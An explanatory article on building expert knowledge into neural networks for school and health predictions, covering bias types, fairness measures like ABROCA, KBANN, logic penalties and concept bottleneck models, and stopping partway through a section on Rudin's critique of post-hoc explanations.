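# Does building expert knowledge into neural networks make high-stakes decisions fairer and easier to understand?

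## The question and the terms it turns on

Neural networks are computer models that learn to make predictions from examples. Researchers have built them to estimate which pupils will struggle, which applicants a university should admit and which patients are in danger. Some want to add expert knowledge, such as clinical rules, theories of learning or admissions criteria. They hope the resulting models will be fairer and produce reasons that a teacher or doctor can use. Whether the models do this depends a good deal on how "fairer" and "reasons" are defined.

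A school may want to know early which pupils will fail mathematics. In *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025) predicted results on Estonia's grade 7 national mathematics test from what the pupils knew in grade 3 and from measures of how they managed their own learning. Their "sub-symbolic" methods, a family that includes neural networks, relied on earlier knowledge and cognitive skill, as one might hope, but also on gender. These methods made little use of metacognition, a pupil's ability to monitor and direct their own thinking. Gender may well help to predict a test score, but a teacher who told parents that their child was at risk because of the child's sex would not have given them a reason or anything to work on.

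A neural network represents a pupil as a row of numbers, such as a test score, a questionnaire answer, and a 0 or 1 for gender. It multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the results to another layer that does the same, until a single number comes out, say 0.7 for the risk of failing. During training, a program compares each output with what happened to a past pupil and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough adjustments, the outputs fit the old records. Training only reduces the error, and using a feature that goes along with failing does that whether or not the feature causes failure. Hooshyar and colleagues point out that a network can even reverse cause and effect, treating self-efficacy, a pupil's belief that they can do the work, as a predictor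 of gender.

Expert knowledge is a broad term. Some of it is causal, such as the knowledge that weak number skills in grade 3 make later mathematics harder because later topics build on them. Some of it consists of rules. In a system that Hooshyar and colleagues describe, experts' IF–THEN rules sort pupils' logged actions and determine when to offer help. Often an expert knows which factors matter but not by how much, and a psychological model of self-regulated learning is largely a list of such factors (motivation, emotion, metacognition and so on). Expert knowledge also includes curricular frameworks, which set out what pupils should learn. All of this becomes *encoded knowledge* when people write it into a model as rules, concepts, structures or constraints, so that the model does not have to learn it from data. One way to encode knowledge is to build a *neural-symbolic* model, which joins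 a neural network with explicit rules or logic.

Building in expert knowledge is partly a return to older practice. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, AI research was dominated by expert systems, which consisted mostly of hand-written rules. As Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues recount in *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025), people could follow such a system's reasoning step by step and change one rule without disturbing the rest. But getting the rules from experts and keeping them current took a lot of work, and the systems handled uncertainty badly. Learning from data removed much of that work, but also much of the experts' influence over the systems.

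### Four different things called bias

A *misleading cue* (statisticians say "spurious correlation") is a feature that goes with the outcome in the training data without being a good reason for it. Gender in the Estonian predictions may be one. As an invented example, suppose the weakest class in the school's records happened to have a teacher who entered homework marks on Fridays. A network could lower its error by treating Friday entries as a sign of poor performance. It would still do so the next year, even if that teacher had moved to the strongest class.

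*Class imbalance* means that one outcome is much rarer than the other in the training set. If 10 pupils in 100 fail, a model that predicts a pass for everybody is right about 90 of them but misses all 10 who fail. This can happen even when every record is correct and no feature is misleading. In Estonia, Hooshyar and colleagues found that both the sub-symbolic methods and the symbolic ones, which use readable rules, did well on balanced data but struggled to identify low performers on imbalanced data.

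*Label bias* is systematic error in the answers that a model trains on. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer chronically ill people specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*). Places are scarce, so a commercial algorithm scored patients to find those who needed the help most. Because its designers had no direct measure of need, it predicted what each patient would cost instead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that, among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

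The disparity comes from unequal access to care. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their bills are higher. A model trained to predict cost therefore underestimates how much care minority patients need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their paper notes that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats, so those percentages may not apply to other hospitals. The mechanism should still apply wherever access to care is unequal and cost is the label.

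A *group gap* is a difference between social groups in a model's errors, scores or decisions. Hooshyar and colleagues recall that when the United Kingdom used an algorithm to estimate A-level grades, which university places depend on, the estimates were systematically biased against certain students and schools. Such a gap can come from a misleading cue, imbalance or bad labels, but it can also appear when the model has none of these faults. For example, if one group of children has had worse teaching, an accurate model will give them higher risk scores.

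A method that fixes one of the four can leave the others unchanged. In the health case, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Comparing prediction errors between the groups would have found nothing wrong, because that check treats the same costs as the right answers. Choosing a better label, such as the number of active chronic conditions, addresses the fault in a way that predicting costs more accurately does not.

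The same holds in the school. Deleting the gender column removes one cue, unless another column stands in for it, but the network still has only ten failing pupils to learn from. Adding artificial examples of failing pupils helps with the shortage, but the network can still rely on Friday entries. If the teachers who gave the "fail" labels marked some children too harshly, the model will copy that harshness after either repair. An expert's rule has the same limits. A rule linking weak number skills to later failure might replace a misleading cue and make up for scarce examples, but it would not correct wrong labels.

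### Recall, AUC and ABROCA

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when failures are rare, because a model that predicts everybody will pass still scores high. Researchers therefore report other measures. The table lists twelve invented pupils, with the risk score a model gave each one and what happened later, which is enough to work out the three measures that matter most here.

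| Girls: risk score | Girls: result | Boys: risk score | Boys: result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | failed | 0.8 | passed |
| 0.7 | passed | 0.7 | failed |
| 0.6 | passed | 0.6 | failed |
| 0.5 | failed | 0.4 | passed |
| 0.3 | passed | 0.3 | passed |
| 0.2 | passed | 0.1 | passed |

*Recall* is the share of true cases that the model finds. If the school offers help to everyone who scores above 0.75, it reaches one girl who would have failed and one boy who would have passed anyway. Four pupils in all would have failed, so recall is 25%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.55 brings in both failing boys and raises recall to 75%, but it also raises false alarms from one to three. Recall depends on the cut-off, and a school can reach 100% recall by flagging every child.

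*AUC* doesn't use a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pupil who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who passes; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two of the girls fail and four pass, which makes eight pairs. The girl at 0.9 outscores all four who pass and the girl at 0.5 outscores two, so the model gets six pairs right and the AUC is 0.75. For the boys it is also six out of eight, so by this measure the model performs equally well for both groups.

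Yet the model does not treat girls and boys alike. At the stricter cut-off it found half of the failing girls and none of the failing boys; at the looser one it found half of the failing girls and all of the failing boys. The ROC curve, which is the curve in "area under the curve" (AUC), shows this difference. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) defines it as a plot of the true positive rate, or recall, against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves. Here the false positive rate is the share of passing pupils whom the model wrongly flags. The girls' curve starts at a height of 0.5, stays there until the model has flagged half of the passing girls, and then rises to 1. The boys' curve stays at 0 until the model has flagged a quarter of the passing boys, and then goes straight to 1.

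*ABROCA* is the area between two such curves. In the notation of *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022), adapted to this example:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \left| ROC_{girls}(t) - ROC_{boys}(t) \right| \, dt$$

Here *t* is the false positive rate. The curves are 0.5 apart over the first half of the range and identical over the second half, so ABROCA is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, where 0 means no difference. The formula needs the absolute value because the girls' curve is higher in the first quarter of the range and the boys' curve is higher in the second, so the differences would otherwise cancel to zero. Because ABROCA ignores the sign of the difference, a school can't tell from 0.25 which group is worse off.

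A value of 0.25 from twelve pupils is also weak evidence of a real difference between groups. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated two groups with identical true curves and found that chance alone pushed ABROCA upwards, because the measure can never fall below zero. The skew depended on sample size and class imbalance. Both are problems in predicting school failure, which tends to involve few failing pupils and even smaller groups.

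More careful work now accounts for gaps that arise by chance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of knowledge tracing (predicting from a pupil's past answers whether the next one will be right), leaves out any group with fewer than 20 students or 200 test answers. It then shuffles the group labels among the students 200 times and recomputes ABROCA after each shuffle. If random groupings often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap is not evidence of unequal treatment. The audit runs 44 such tests, so it also corrects for the chance that some would look significant by luck. An ABROCA reported without such checks is weak evidence for or against unequal treatment, especially if it is small and comes from a small sample.

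All three measures take the recorded outcome as the truth. None of them can detect label bias.

### Three senses of "opaque"

People who call a neural network a black box may be making any of three complaints. The most literal is that nobody can trace the computation. In an expert system, a reader can follow a conclusion back through the rules that produced it. A network spreads what it has learned across its weighted connections, as Hooshyar and colleagues put it, and there may be no single weight that stands for "weak at fractions". Anyone who has the model can redo every multiplication, but doing so won't show them what the multiplications represent.

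That leads to a separate complaint, that nobody can state the reasons for a network's decision. A full print-out of the arithmetic is not a reason, and a doctor can give an excellent reason for a diagnosis without knowing what her neurons were doing. Many researchers try to supply reasons with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method such as LIME or SHAP produces after the prediction is made, typically as a list of the features that influenced it most. Hooshyar and colleagues warn that such a list may leave out a feature the prediction relied on.

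The person affected by a decision may also be unable to contest it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page points out that when nobody can find out why a system made a decision about hiring or public benefits, it becomes hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged. An explanation helps, but to contest a decision, the person also has to know that a system was involved, see what data it used, and reach somebody who can change the outcome. If a university ranks applicants by a secret one-line formula, the procedure is fully traceable, but the applicants have no way to challenge it. A pupil with a right to have their work marked again by a person can challenge a neural network's grade even if no one can explain it.

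Encoded knowledge most directly affects how reasons for a decision are stated, because it can make a model work in terms that teachers and doctors already use. Some designs may also make the computation easier to trace. Only the institution can grant a right of appeal.

### High stakes and the European high-risk category

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can do a person serious and lasting harm. Education qualifies because, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, AI systems used in it may determine the "educational and professional course of a person's life", and with it the ability to earn a living. The stakes depend on how a model is used. A teacher might respond to a risk score by sitting down with a child for half an hour, or a school might use the same score to put that child in a lower track for years.

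European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act classes AI uses as "high-risk" if they can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. In education it lists four: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and watching for cheating in tests. The rules for these uses will not apply until 2 December 2027, the starting date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and the Council signed on 8 July 2026. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and most of those standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

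The school's warning tool may fall outside the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that grades work towards a final mark is high-risk, while a learning analytics platform that tracks pupils' progress and offers insights to teachers is not. A tool that only flags pupils who might need help to their teachers looks like the learning analytics platform. The tool would be high-risk if the school used the same scores in final grades or to decide which level of class a pupil enters.

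## How expert knowledge is built into a neural network

Expert knowledge usually starts as a sentence, such as "a pupil who uses both conditionals and loops has grasped the main programming concepts". A neural network contains only numbers, so somebody has to turn the sentence into numbers and decide where to put them. *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three places: the inputs, the structure of the network, and the training objective (or "loss"), which is the quantity that training is meant to reduce. One special case of structure is a layer in the middle of the network whose units stand for concepts that people have named.

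Where expert knowledge is built into a network matters because most networks keep learning from data afterward. If the data contradict the expert, training can undo everything the expert put in under some designs but cannot change it under others.

People have to make expert knowledge precise before they can build it into a network, wherever they choose to put it. *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning* (Magnini, 2026) gives an example based on American public health guidelines for type 2 diabetes. One rule classes a patient as diabetic if blood glucose is at least 125 mg/dL and body mass index is at least 30. Another classes a patient as not diabetic if glucose is at most 100 and body mass index is at most 25. A patient with a glucose of 180 and a body mass index of 24 meets neither rule. A doctor would hardly notice this gap, but a model has to learn from data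 how to classify such patients.

### Through the inputs

The simplest method changes the input data and leaves the network itself unchanged. A chemist might add a column to the data that holds 1 if a molecule has three fused benzene rings and 0 otherwise. Dash and colleagues describe programs that build such columns automatically from definitions of a benzene ring and of fused rings. But somebody must specify every useful combination in advance, and there are so many possible combinations that researchers usually select the features in a separate step before training.

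Knowledge can also enter the network as a knowledge graph, which links entities by labelled relations such as "causes". In one system for health records, the model finds the part of a medical graph around each medical event and uses the relations there to compute an attention score, which sets how heavily it weighs a piece of information. Nearly half of the 117 methods in the survey that Magnini draws on use knowledge graphs.

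How strictly an expert's features constrain the network depends on whether they are added to the raw data or replace it. If they are added, training can set their weights close to zero, so that they barely affect the output. If they replace the raw data, the network can use only the facts the expert chose, but training still determines how much each one counts and may get the direction of its effect wrong.

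Replacing essays and letters with scores on an expert's criteria used to be impractical because no simple program could do the scoring, but language models can. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses a language model, gpt-5-mini, to grade each essay on seven aspects, with a rubric written to mirror the one admissions officers use. The grammar score depends on the number and severity of errors. The leadership potential score depends on whether the applicant names a specific future role and how much detail they give about the role and their plans for reaching it. Admissions officers reported paying particular attention to one of the five essays, so the paper adds seven separate scores for that essay, for a total of 14 features. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) extends the approach to whole applications, with 396 features.

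A model that receives only these *rubric features* cannot be influenced by wording that hints at an applicant's background, unless that wording has already affected one of the scores. But this approach moves part of the judgement into the language model, whose grading may have its own biases. The weights on the scores also still come from training, often on past decisions.

### Through the structure: KBANN

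Experts often know which facts matter and how they combine, and a network's structure can express those combinations. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes a method called KBANN that translates a set of rules into a network that gives the same answers as the rules, then trains that network on examples.

Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang (2023), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Knowledge*, adapted KBANN for AutoThinking, a game in which players guide a mouse through a maze by arranging icons that stand for programming commands. They wrote three rules: a good final score requires a grasp of concepts and skills; concepts require conditionals (acting only if something is true) and loops (repeating an action); and skills require debugging, simulation and the use of functions.

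When several rules can reach the same conclusion, KBANN first gives each rule its own unit, and any of those units can switch on the conclusion. Suppose a pupil counts as skilled if either conditions 1, 2 and 3 hold or conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 hold. If all seven conditions instead fed one unit with equal weights, a unit that switched on for 1, 2 and 3 would also switch on for 1, 3, 4 and 7, which satisfies neither rule.

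Next it maps the rules onto a network. Observed facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units (units between input and output), and the final conclusion becomes the output unit. In the game, conditionals and loops are inputs, "concepts" is a hidden unit and the final score is the output. Each condition in a rule becomes a connection with a weight of 4, which Towell and Shavlik chose because it worked well in their tests.

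The rule "concepts if conditionals and loops" then needs two weights of 4 and a bias, a constant that the unit adds to its total, of −6. Let *c* be 1 if the pupil uses conditionals and 0 if not, and let *l* be the same for loops. The unit's output is

$$\text{concepts} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4c + 4l - 6)}}$$

If both conditions hold, the total is 8 − 6 = 2 and the output is about 0.88. If only one holds, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is about 0.12. If neither holds, the output is close to zero. The bias works because 6 is halfway between the 4 that one condition adds and the 8 that two add. For a rule with *P* conditions, the bias is −(*P* − ½) × 4, so the skills rule, which has three conditions, needs a bias of −10. A condition that must be false gets a weight of −4. If any one of several conditions is enough, the bias is −2.

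These outputs are close to 0 and 1 but don't reach them, and the gap grows from layer to layer. A pupil who meets every condition gets 0.88 for concepts and 0.88 for skills. The final unit's total is then 3.52 + 3.52 − 6, or about 1.05, which gives an output of only 0.74. That is still correctly above 0.5, but a long chain of rules would need larger weights to keep its outputs close to 0 or 1.

So far the network can do only what the rules do. The remaining steps make room for learning:

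1. KBANN numbers the units by level, meaning the length of the longest path back to an input.
2. The user may add spare hidden units, which can come to stand for combinations that the rules lack.
3. Experts add inputs that the rules leave out but that they believe are relevant.
4. KBANN connects every unit to all the units on the next level, giving each new connection a weight of zero.
5. It shifts all the weights by tiny random amounts, so that identical units do not change in lockstep.

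A connection with a weight of zero has no effect at first, but training can strengthen it. A feature the experts never mentioned can then influence a conclusion they named.

### What training does to a rule

Suppose the records show that a pupil who used loops but no conditionals has mastered the concepts. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the concepts unit as the network's output. The unit gives 0.12 where the record has 1, an error of 0.88. With cross-entropy, the error measure that Towell and Shavlik used, training changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the loop weight rises from 4 to 4.44 and the bias from −6 to −5.56. The weight on conditionals stays at 4 because its input was 0. The unit now gives 0.25 for the same pupil.

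After two more pupils like this one, the loop weight is 5.11, the bias is −4.89, and the output for loops alone is 0.56. Three examples have changed the rule from "conditionals and loops" to something close to "loops". In a real network the change is usually slower, because the step size is smaller and examples from other pupils move the weights in the opposite direction. The concepts unit is also hidden, so backpropagation, the standard training procedure, passes only a share of the error in the final score back to it through the connections.

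The choice of error measure matters more in a network made from rules than in an ordinary one, because its outputs start close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. The older squared-error measure shrinks corrections to such outputs, so it would correct the worst mistakes most slowly. With that measure, the first correction would have been about a tenth as large.

The rule was still intact in the AutoThinking network after training. In the concepts unit, conditionals and loops each had a weight of 3.00, against a threshold of 4.61. If inputs are 0 or 1 and nothing else contributes, the unit's output is about 0.80 when both are present and 0.17 when only one is. The unit had also gained a weight of 0.25 for the number of small pieces of cheese a player collected, which is not in the rule. Hooshyar and colleagues describe the starting weights only as high, so it is hard to tell how much training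 changed them.

Basic KBANN deliberately lets training change any of its rules, because Towell and Shavlik wanted to use rules that were only roughly right. One of their test problems was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. The rules they took from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters in their data, so those rules were useful only if training could correct them.

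For an expert who wants more say, they offer two options. One adds a charge for moving a weight *w* away from its starting value:

$$\lambda \sum \frac{(w - w_{\text{start}})^2}{1 + (w - w_{\text{start}})^2}$$

Here λ (lambda) scales the penalty. Moving a weight by 1 adds a penalty of half of λ, and moving it by 10 adds 99% of λ. The penalty for any one weight never exceeds λ, so it discourages small drifts but still lets a strong pattern in the data override a rule completely. The stricter option is to freeze a unit, so that neither its bias nor its incoming weights can change. Towell and Shavlik did this for units that only express definitions, such as a symbol that means "C or T" in a DNA sequence. Separating definitions from other rules seems useful in schools and hospitals too. Training shouldn't change what "failed the test" means, but it should probably be able to revise a claim about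 what leads to failure if the data contradict it.

After training, a procedure can turn the network back into rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, group connections with similar weights, replace each weight with its group's average, drop the groups that make no difference, readjust the biases and write out what is left as rules. The result might be "if 3 of these 4 conditions hold, then A". The names in such a rule are right only if each unit means the same thing after training as it did before. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general. The AutoThinking network is trained only on the final score, so nothing in its training ensures that the concepts unit still measures concepts.

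### Rules inside a logic program

KBANN needs a fixed list of inputs, which suits a finished game better than a school year, when one pupil may have answered five questions and another four hundred. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) handle these varying records by writing the whole model as a *differentiable logic program*. Its rules contain variables, so one rule can cover any pupil, skill and moment. "Differentiable" means the program computes each rule with smooth functions, so backpropagation can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the error.

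The Responsible-DKT model predicts whether a pupil's next answer will be right. It first records each answer as a set of facts: the skill, the quiz, whether the answer was right, and which answer came next. It then matches the rules to those facts and builds a network for each pupil, which is larger if the pupil has a longer history. All these networks share the same weights. Most of the prediction comes from a recurrent network, which reads the answers in order and updates a summary of them as it goes.

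The expert knowledge consists of two rules. Two correct answers in a row on a skill or quiz trigger "mastered", and three wrong answers trigger "not mastered". Research suggests that pupils typically need about seven opportunities to master a piece of knowledge, but the researchers chose lower thresholds because many histories in the data were short. Once triggered, each rule adds its own contribution to the prediction.

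In an example with invented numbers, the recurrent part contributes 1.0, which corresponds to a 73% chance of a correct answer. Adding −1.5 from the "not mastered" rule lowers the total to −0.5 and the chance to 38%. If the recurrent part contributed 4 instead, the same rule would leave the chance at 92%. This is consistent with Hooshyar and colleagues' statement that the rules "modulate rather than override" the neural predictions.

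Training normally sets the weights of the rules as well, so the expert specifies only which patterns the rules detect. In the model's equations both rules have the same form, and the weight determines whether "not mastered" lowers the prediction, raises it or leaves it unchanged. The researchers could instead fix the weights, which would stop training from removing a rule's effect. Even then, a larger contribution from the recurrent part can outweigh the rule's, so the prediction may still not follow the rule.

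### Through the training objective

An expert may not want to design a network at all. The alternative is to take any network and charge it during training for breaking a rule. In a July 2026 review, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, write the general form as

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{rules}}$$

The first term measures how far the predictions are from the recorded answers, the second measures how badly the predictions break the rules, and λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

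To compute the second term, somebody has to turn "if A then B" into a number. The rule fails in only one situation, when A is true and B is false. If the network gives A a probability of *a* and B a probability of *b*, and the two are treated as independent, the chance of that situation is *a*(1 − *b*). The truth of the rule is whatever remains:

$$\text{truth} = 1 - a(1 - b), \qquad \text{penalty} = -\ln(\text{truth})$$

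Let A be "this pupil's number skills are weak" and B be "this pupil will fail mathematics". If A has a value of 0.9 and B has a value of 0.3, the truth of the rule "if A, then B" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, and the penalty is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99. Raising B to 0.8 would raise the truth to 0.82 and lower the penalty to 0.20. Researchers use several other formulas for the truth of a rule, but they share the idea that a worse violation gets a larger penalty.

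Lowering A also reduces the penalty. If A drops from 0.9 to 0.2 while B stays at 0.3, the penalty falls to 0.15. If the network estimates A itself, it can satisfy the rule by underestimating how many pupils have weak number skills, which the expert did not intend. If A is a measured fact, such as a test result, the network can change only B.

Now suppose that A is fixed at 0.9 and the rule is false for this pupil. Her number skills are weak, but she passed, perhaps because a grandparent taught her every evening. The task term pushes B down towards 0, but the rule term still pushes it up as before, because its formula doesn't include her result. With B at 0.3 and λ at 1, the upward push is stronger (2.43 against 1.43), so training makes the prediction worse. If the network could set B for her alone, B would settle at about 0.44. With λ at 2 it would settle at about 0.63, and the school would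 flag a pupil who had passed. With λ at 0.1 it would fall to 0.

The same push would help if the record were wrong. If a teacher had marked a struggling child as passing, the rule would pull the prediction towards the truth. The penalty works the same way whether the rule or the label is wrong, so whoever chooses λ is in effect deciding how far to trust the expert over the records. Stan and colleagues note that a larger λ enforces stronger compliance with the rules but can reduce accuracy when the rules are incomplete or mis-specified.

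No value of λ guarantees that the network will obey the rule for the next pupil, because the penalty affects the weights only during training. In a method that Magnini presents, an extra layer at the end of the network measures how far the predictions violate the rules, and the developer removes it before anyone uses the model. A hospital that wanted certainty about the diabetes guideline would have to check each prediction against it separately, or choose a design that makes violations impossible. Stan and colleagues reserve the word "guarantee" for constraints of that kind, which restrict the computation itself.

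### Outputs that can move in only one direction

A *monotonic constraint*, one of the simplest restrictions of this kind, ensures that increasing a given input never lowers the output, or never raises it. Experts often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A doctor may not know how much an extra 10 mg/dL of glucose adds to the risk of diabetes, but she can be sure that it does not lower the risk.

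A developer can build a network so that a higher glucose reading never lowers the risk score if the patient's other inputs stay the same. This is guaranteed if every weight on every path from glucose to the output is positive and every unit's output rises with its total input. One way to keep a weight positive is to have training adjust a number *v* and use *e*<sup>*v*</sup> as the weight, since *e*<sup>*v*</sup> is always above zero. The guarantee holds for all patients, including those unlike any in the training data.

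The constraint can also be a penalty added to the training loss whenever the risk score falls as glucose rises among the examples checked. Penalties are easier to add to an existing network, but they apply only to the examples checked, so the score may still fall as glucose rises between those examples or beyond them.

Even the built-in version of the constraint controls only the direction of glucose's effect. Training can still shrink the weight until glucose has almost no effect. If the direction is wrong, more data cannot correct it. A rule that more glucose never means less risk suits a model of diabetes. In an emergency department it would be dangerous, because very low blood glucose can kill, and the model could not score such a patient as higher risk than an otherwise identical patient with normal glucose.

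### Through a layer of named concepts

Teachers and doctors tend to reason through intermediate judgements. A teacher looks at a pile of work, concludes that a pupil is shaky on fractions and rarely checks her answers, and only then worries about the exam. A *concept bottleneck model* copies that arrangement. One part of the network predicts a list of human-named concepts from the raw data, and another part makes the decision from those concepts alone:

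$$\text{raw data} \rightarrow \text{concept scores} \rightarrow \text{decision}$$

The expert supplies the list of concepts and, usually, a label for each concept in each training example, so somebody has to record for hundreds of pupils whether they were fluent with fractions. This labelling is expensive, but it fixes a weakness of KBANN. Training compares each concept score with a human judgement of that concept, whereas only the starting weights tie KBANN's concepts unit to its name. KBANN also adds connections that let other features affect its output, while a bottleneck model bases its prediction only on the concepts.

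Developers can train the two parts one after the other or both together. Training them together usually means adding the error on the concepts to the error on the decision, with a weight that sets their relative importance, so developers face the same kind of compromise as with the logic penalty. If the decision error has much more weight, the concept scores may drift towards whatever improves the decision. Stan and colleagues list this trade-off and the need for good concept labels among the method's difficulties.

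Suppose the second part of a model computes the risk of failing from fluency with fractions (*F*) and the habit of checking answers (*C*), each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2 - 3F - C)}}$$

A pupil with *F* at 0.2 and *C* at 0.5 gets a risk of 0.71. Her teacher knows she is fluent with fractions and did badly on the day because she was ill. He sets *F* to 1, and the risk drops to 0.18. Few other designs let a person correct one step of a decision and see the result at once. The second part can be a formula with learned weights or a set of rules that experts wrote.

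The design guarantees that the decision depends only on the concept scores. The decision cannot reflect a concept that is missing from the list, however important. The design also does not ensure that a score is accurate or that it represents only the concept it is named after, since concept scores can carry hidden information about the raw data.

The table compares the routes on what each asks of the expert and what the expert can count on in return.

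| Route | The expert supplies | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra input features | Facts or relations worth considering | The network has the information | That it uses the information, or uses it in the right direction |
| Rubric features in place of raw text | Scoring criteria | The text affects the decision only through the scores | Accurate scoring, or sensible weights on the scores |
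| KBANN | IF–THEN rules that are roughly right | The network starts out following the rules | That it still follows them after training, unless the developer freezes the units |
| Logic program with learnable weights | Patterns that count as evidence | A triggered rule feeds into the prediction through its own weight | The size or direction of its effect |
| Logic penalty | Rules, and how much they should matter | Breaking a rule has a cost during training | Compliance in any particular case |
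| Built-in monotonic constraint | The direction of an effect | The output never moves the other way while other inputs stay the same | That the effect has the right size, or that the direction is correct |
| Concept bottleneck model | Named concepts and labelled examples | The decision uses the concept scores alone | That the scores are accurate, complete or free of hidden information |

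## Four views on whether it helps

Researchers disagree about whether these methods are worth the effort. Some think rules and neural networks make up for each other's weaknesses. Others would replace the neural network with a model simple enough to read if it predicts just as well, at least for decisions about a pupil's or patient's future. A third group expects built-in knowledge to hold models back as computing gets cheaper, and other critics think the problem lies in the experts' knowledge itself.

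### Combine rules and networks

Hooshyar and colleagues argue for building expert knowledge into networks used in schools because school records are often few and seldom cover every kind of pupil equally well. A network can't learn from these records alone which features cause failure and which are only correlated with it. Research on other pupils has already answered some of these questions, and adding the answers to the model should steer training towards the causes.

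Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that, besides IF–THEN rules, experts could tell a model how much a factor matters. For instance, how often pupils assess themselves may be a better indicator of their metacognition than how they structure information. Experts could also specify which factors work together, such as metacognition and emotional state during a task.

A rule also needs no examples. If a school's records contain only ten failing pupils, a rule about weak number skills still applies to an eleventh who resembles none of them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same case for medicine, where curated catalogues of medical concepts can describe patterns that appear only partly in the data. When medical knowledge changes, a small update to the catalogue may also reduce how much a hospital has to retrain its model.

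The remaining premise is that a model built from experts' terms can show the reasons for its predictions in those terms, without a post-hoc explanation. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, accept this only for some designs. If the rules remain a separate part of the finished model, rather than only a penalty during training, a teacher can trace which concepts led to a prediction and correct one that is wrong. Even a full trace doesn't show how the network arrived at the concepts, such as "weak at fractions".

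The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez has long argued for neural-symbolic AI well beyond education. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) describe a cycle in which developers extract readable rules from a network as it learns, reason formally about them, and put the knowledge back into it. This cycle also makes the network smaller. The experts don't have to be right at the start, because training can revise a rule that the data contradict. The three researchers also propose adding a module to the output of a large network to enforce a fairness or safety requirement, with a mathematical proof that the module is equivalent to the requirement. Guaranteeing a rule conflicts with letting training revise it, so developers would have to decide which rules to guarantee and which to leave open to revision.

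*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), which d'Avila Garcez co-wrote, argues that such combinations suit settings where stakes are high or data is scarce, and that they already account for some of AI's best-known successes. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, uses a neural network to guide a search through legal moves. AlphaProof uses one to guide a search through the steps of a formal mathematical proof. But users can add knowledge to these systems far more easily than they can get explanations from them. The paper concedes that AlphaGo cannot explain why a move is promising, and that AlphaProof cannot explain why it tries a particular intermediate result.

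Supporters of the approach also warn that it can fail. Marra and colleagues note that wrong or overly strict rules can make a model worse, and that a model can satisfy every rule while giving the symbols a meaning nobody intended. They describe a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. The system may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way. Its decisions are correct until somebody reuses its concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. In a school, a unit labelled "weak number skills" could come to represent frequent absence, which would mislead a teacher who read the label.

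### Use a model that people can read throughout

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to the common practice of building a black box and then a second model to explain it. She points out that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell a given defendant or patient whether their explanation is wrong.

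An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, and both are correlated with race in Rudin's datasets. An explanatory model could therefore imitate the predictions fairly well by using race, and a defendant would hear that the score depended on race even though the original model never used it.

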